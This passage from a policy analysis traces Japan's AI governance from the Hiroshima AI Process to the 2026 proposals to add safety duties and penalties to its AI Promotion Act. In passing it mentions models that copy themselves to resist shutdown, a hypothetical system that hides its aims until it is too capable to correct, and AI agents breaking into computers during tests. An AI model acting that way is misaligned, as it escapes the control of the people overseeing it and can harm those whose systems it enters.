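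Kishida also hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima that month, where the leaders agreed to hold talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. The talks led in October to a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should look for dangers before and after release, share information about incidents and publish what their systems can and can't do, but no one can fine a developer that ignores it. The listed risks include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves or train other models. A model that can copy itself is harder to switch off, so this risk is closer to loss of control than any of the council's headings. The code doesn't mention extinction. Seven governments and the European Union negotiated it, so it is weak evidence of what officials in Tokyo believed.

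Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, a few months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. The institute evaluates models and writes guidance, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

### The law Japan passed and the one it left out

In the same month, four lawyers and an academic who advised the LDP asked whether Japan needed a law to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. Their paper, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), noted that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards regulating these models.

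In May, the Cabinet Office summarized its thinking on AI rules in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). It equated AI with innovation, but added that innovation needs suitable guardrails. Its examples of risk were faulty products, violations of privacy and fairness, threats to national security, crime and damage to property rights. It proposed considering whether public safety required a law, in addition to guidelines, for developers of high-impact, high-risk systems.

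By December 2024 the council and its study group had decided that legal regulation should apply only where the government can't expect companies to deal with a problem voluntarily, according to Jiji's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024). Under this test, even a large danger doesn't justify a law unless officials have reason to think that companies won't handle it themselves, and in 2024 the largest AI companies were publishing their own safety policies.

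The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed on 28 May 2025, contains no special rules for frontier models. It created a headquarters made up of all the cabinet ministers and led by the prime minister, and it requires the government to write a national AI plan. Officials can collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and offer guidance and advice. Businesses that use AI are supposed to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for those that refuse. Legislators gave crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of harm, which are all things people do with AI, whereas the extinction argument is about what an AI might do on its own.

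The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan that December. According to its official summary, the plan was meant to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials divided it into four parts: using AI, creating it, making it more reliable and working alongside it. The plan assigns duties to ministries, not companies.

### Why the government wants people to use AI

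Officials most often justify promoting AI by citing Japan's shortage of workers. At a meeting with robotics companies on 12 November 2026, Takaichi said that "physical AI", AI that controls robots and other machines, doesn't take people's jobs but relieves labour shortages that are becoming severe in the regions. The Prime Minister's Office's *フィジカルＡＩ関連企業との意見交換会* (2026) records her targets of about ten million AI robots by 2040 and sales of 20 trillion yen, more than 30% of the world market. Generative AI use is low in some of the sectors that most need workers, at 8.9% in health, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), a report from the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

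Takaichi also wants growth. In her policy speech of 5 October 2026, she said people had worked hard for nearly thirty years while their pay barely rose. She warned that companies, jobs and investment would move abroad if Japan stood still while other countries competed through industrial policy. Officials worry about dependence on foreign technology. According to a Cabinet Office discussion paper of April 2026, the first Basic Plan cited the need to restrain Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own. In July, a Cabinet Office speaker showed an audience a table of nine humanoid robots, of which five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian (内閣府, 2026).

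This helps explain why officials could hear the warnings without feeling that they had to choose between heeding them and promoting AI. It doesn't answer the extinction argument, since a country can be short of care workers and still have reason to fear a superintelligence. But the slowdown argument concerns a few laboratories, mostly American, while Japan's policy is mainly about getting hospitals, town halls and factories to use AI, much of which would be possible with existing systems. A government could consistently promote adoption at home and support a slowdown abroad. The two aims conflict where Japanese customers help fund the race to build more powerful AI, and where the government wants Japanese companies to build their own powerful models.

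### Public worry as a reason and as an obstacle

On its page about the AI Promotion Act, the Cabinet Office acknowledges that many people in Japan feel anxious (不安) about the risks of AI. It gives this as a reason for the law, along with Japan's lag in developing and using AI.

Takaichi also cited growing anxiety about the safety of AI when she told ministers to expand the AI Safety Institute towards 200 people, the size of Britain's. The Cabinet Office paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* also quotes an LDP committee that wanted the staff to grow from 30 to 60 first, with experts from every ministry and salaries above the normal civil service scale. The 200 figure is a target, not a count of current staff, but money and posts are better evidence of concern than a sentence in a plan.

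In the order as the Cabinet Office quotes it, Takaichi doesn't specify what people were anxious about. The LDP committee wanted a stronger institute so that Japan could promote innovation and manage risk together, and called the institute the core of the effort to develop and use "trustworthy AI". The first Basic Plan has the same phrase in its subtitle, "Japan's revival through trustworthy AI". The party went further in 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), proposing in one heading a shift from the strength of regulation to "the design of trust". On this view, people will use AI once they trust it, so money spent on safety also promotes adoption.

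In an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, an outside analyst argues more openly that pessimism could hold back the government's efforts unless someone counters it. Among officials, Akiko Murakami came closest to this view in 2024, when, as head of the institute, she said that people overestimate risks they don't understand.

Trust works well as a goal for ordinary products. If a hospital's software often makes mistakes, nurses will stop using it, and fixing the mistakes makes patients safer and the software more popular. The extinction argument is about a system that behaves well until it is too capable to correct. People would trust such a system and use it widely, so a government that measured safety by public confidence would wrongly conclude that it was safe. The larger institute could help if its staff test for hidden aims as well as for false or offensive output.

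### What the government had decided before September

Several measures that might look like a response to Coxon were under way before he resigned. On 19 December 2025, Takaichi told Kimi Onoda, then the minister in charge of AI, to expand the new Basic Plan by the following summer. According to the April discussion paper, officials met in February and March to discuss strengthening the AI Safety Institute.

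Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at hacking, then influenced the content of the revision. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that officials had models like it in mind when they published a draft on 19 June that warned of cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July and called for constantly stronger defences. Jiji described the revision as a response to rapid innovation such as Mythos. But Takaichi had already set the summer deadline, so Mythos can explain the emphasis on cyberattacks but not the decision to revise the plan.

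The second plan still aims to spread AI. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) summarises its main aims as faster deployment of AI agents, less dependence on particular suppliers or countries, and measures to make AI more reliable. According to the draft's contents page, about three of the fourteen pages on concrete measures cover AI governance, and the rest cover adoption, development and changes in industry and society.

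The most important evidence about cause is Takaichi's speech to the AI headquarters on 10 July. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), she said that high-performance AI could solve Japan's problems and increase its strength, but that it also brought new risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. She promised public and private investment, robots, and an overhaul of regulations to assume the use of AI. She then announced a "proactive review" (能動的な見直し) of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. She did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction, so the review that led to November's proposals began as a response to people using AI for cyberattacks.

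### The proposals of November 2026

The government continued both parts of this policy after the September alarm. On 17 September, five days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Takaichi introduced a new cabinet and assigned Hiroshi Nakatsuka, the minister for regulatory reform, to review rules that hold back growth. A new council on AI and digital reform met for half an hour on 22 October. The AI Promotion Act was one of its five topics, but the council planned to report by the end of the year on speeding up adoption and to work out stronger AI governance only after that, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026).

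A working group of seven met on 28 October to consider the law itself. Three of its members, Keiji Tonomura, Jun Okada and Naoto Ikegai, had worked on the LDP draft of February 2024. The group said it met because of growing concern that high-performance AI, through misuse or unexpected behaviour, could seriously endanger people's lives. Two articles on the small news site 日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) and *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), give the fullest account of the group's papers and quote them at length.

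| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Working group's outline, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies concerned | Businesses that use AI | Providers of the most capable AI services, including foreign ones with enough users in Japan |
| Safety measures | None required | Required against specified risks |
| Information | Officials may ask, with no penalty for refusal | Companies must report serious harm and answer official requests |
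| Official response | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |

The working group wanted a smaller change than the table suggests. Its outline said that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be "not appropriate" (妥当ではない) and that there was "no need to change" (変える必要はない) the basic policy of promoting AI to make Japan more competitive. A company would face a penalty only if it neglected safety and then failed to do what officials asked of it.

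To justify acting now, the group cited cyberattacks, unexpected behaviour by AI, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It noted that California and the European Union already place duties on developers. It also disclosed that some companies, which the outline doesn't name, had not cooperated with a government inquiry under the 2025 Act. In 2024 the government's advisers had accepted legal regulation where they couldn't expect voluntary action, and the inquiry had now shown that companies wouldn't always act voluntarily. Officials could therefore have reached the November proposals from their own principle, without believing anything Coxon wrote.

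#### Unexpected behaviour or loss of control

The official phrase for what an AI might do on its own is 予期しない動き, "unexpected behaviour", which could describe a chatbot giving a strange answer or an agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Two Chinese reports based on the Kyodo news agency, ifeng's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026) and Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), used the stronger term "out of control" (失控). Kyodo's own Japanese may have been milder, but the wording of the Chinese reports is much closer to the September warnings than the working group's was.

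The group came closest to the extinction argument when it wrote of "unknown risks" (未知のリスク) and harm on an unprecedented scale. It limited new rules to fields where such risks were becoming concrete. This limit sensibly keeps officials from legislating against every imaginable danger, but it suits cyberattacks, which people can count, much better than extinction, which can't happen on a small scale first. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are probably as concrete as early evidence of humans losing control of AI will get, and the phrase "unexpected behaviour" at least covers them.

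The proposals would do less about superintelligence than about hacking. They apply to companies that provide AI as a service, while Coxon feared a self-improving system inside a laboratory, and such a system might never go on sale. At the first meeting, someone pointed out that no rules covered companies' development of models or experiments with them, and the secretariat left open how to regulate those stages. Some of the break-ins happened during tests. If the final bill covers only services on the market, a company could meet all its legal duties in Japan and still lose control of an unreleased model.

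#### Penalties and the companies' evidence

The government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill on Friday 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Companies that disobey orders could face fines of up to 100 million yen, or about $628,000, and individuals up to a year in prison. Faisal (2026) gives these figures in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a Pakistani technology site, and they need checking against the bill. If they are right, the maximum fine is below California's $1 million and far below the European Union's, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine would be negligible for Anthropic after its share sale, but the prison term might well concern its managers in Tokyo.

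The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm told it that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" (不十分) and supported government oversight of frontier developers, compulsory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted the reports that companies already make under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards a legal duty. Google asked the group to avoid rigid rules and any duties before release. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds Japanese models, wanted foreign providers to face the same rules, so that the burden would not fall mainly on domestic companies.

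This is the clearest known way a company that warned of the danger in September could have influenced the law. But the secretariat presented its draft of duties, reports and orders at the same meeting, so Anthropic's evidence that day can't have led to them. The group's later outline includes several points the companies requested, such as protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign laws. Those points make compliance easier for companies without making the rules stricter.

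### The Diet and the parties

On 8 October, Takaichi told the Lower House that "AI" was still the right name for now, when asked during party leaders' questions whether Japan should follow President Trump in renaming it "SI", for superintelligence, according to 经济日报's *是AI是SI，高市早苗跟特朗普“唱反调”* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report that cites Kyodo. She rejected a label that would have made the technology sound more powerful, but her answer does not show whether she considers superintelligence possible or dangerous.

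On 10 November Toshiharu Furukawa, the digital minister, who now also handles AI strategy, told reporters that Takaichi had spoken the night before at an international conference on AI security hosted by France. She had promised to press on with reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules. Furukawa, whose account too was about security, added that Japan would share its safety institute's knowledge with other countries and hoped to host an AI summit soon.

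We don't know whether any member of the Diet has asked a minister about human extinction from AI. The minutes are public, so someone could find out quickly by searching them for AI alongside 絶滅 (extinction), 滅亡 (destruction) and 超知能 (superintelligence), and comparing the months before and after September 2026.

The Liberal Democratic Party's position is the best documented and the most important, since the party won 316 Lower House seats in February 2026 and governs with the Japan Innovation Party. The English overview of its latest white paper, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), describes AI changing from a tool into an actor that makes and carries out its own plans. This is close to a premise of the extinction argument, but the party drew a different conclusion and subtitled the paper "Japan's Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation".

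The positions of smaller parties on extinction are harder to establish. The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Akahata, gave Coxon's warning a prominent headline and reported the call for a slowdown. Takahiro Anno, the engineer who leads Team Mirai, endorsed the Kodansha book on AGI on its cover, and the publisher's advertising for the book mentioned human extinction. Neither the coverage nor the endorsement commits a party to a policy. The parties will have to take clearer positions when the Diet debates the bill, because they can propose amendments to widen it, weaken it or extend it to models still in development.

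### Did the warnings have any effect?

The warnings may have had no effect, and the dates support this reading well. The LDP chose adoption before the extinction statement, Takaichi ordered the review of the law before Coxon resigned, and in November 2026 the working group saw no need to change the policy. But this reading does not explain what changed between July and November. Takaichi's July speech mentioned misuse and the government's ability to evaluate AI. The November outline added compulsory safety measures, orders, penalties and the possibility of an AI acting unexpectedly without anybody misusing it.

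The passages on unexpected behaviour may have been a response to the warnings or to the break-ins that companies disclosed over the same weeks, or a working group may simply have been doing what Takaichi had asked for. Drafts and briefing notes, which researchers could request under Japan's information disclosure law, could help show which. If the September warnings mattered, documents from August should lack these passages, and later ones should cite Coxon or Amodei. If the break-ins mattered, officials should cite the incidents, and the first changes should follow the first disclosures in July.

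According to a second reading, officials responded to the warnings with a safety institute and international guidelines, neither of which slowed the adoption of AI. This mostly fits the years from 2023 to 2025, when Japan gained a code of conduct that mentions models copying themselves and an institute that tests AI, while ministries went on promoting it. But Japan may have created both for diplomatic reasons, since it chaired the G7 in 2023 and its allies were founding similar institutes. Showing that officials were responding to warnings of extinction, rather than keeping up with Britain, would require evidence that they discussed extinction when they made those decisions. The binding duties of 2026 also go beyond guidelines, though the working group designed them so that most businesses using AI would hardly notice them.

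The remaining possibility is that the government's enthusiasm for AI set the agenda for the press and so muted coverage of extinction. Newspapers had plenty of official announcements about AI strategy to report, but Maruyama's study of editorials is little help in testing this idea because it covered only editorials about a government plan. Coverage in late 2026 is evidence against a strong version of the idea. TV Asahi's bureau chief called for a brake on AI development while the cabinet was promoting it, and the reports based on Kyodo described the bill in more alarming terms than the officials drafting it did.

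A weaker version of the claim that government policy muted the warnings could still be true of 2023. Political reporters in Tokyo get much of their news from ministry briefings, and the 22-word statement about extinction came from abroad with no briefing. Researchers could test this by comparing articles by political and science reporters in the same newspapers. If policy muted the warnings, political reporters should have ignored extinction far more often than science reporters, especially in weeks when ministers made AI announcements.
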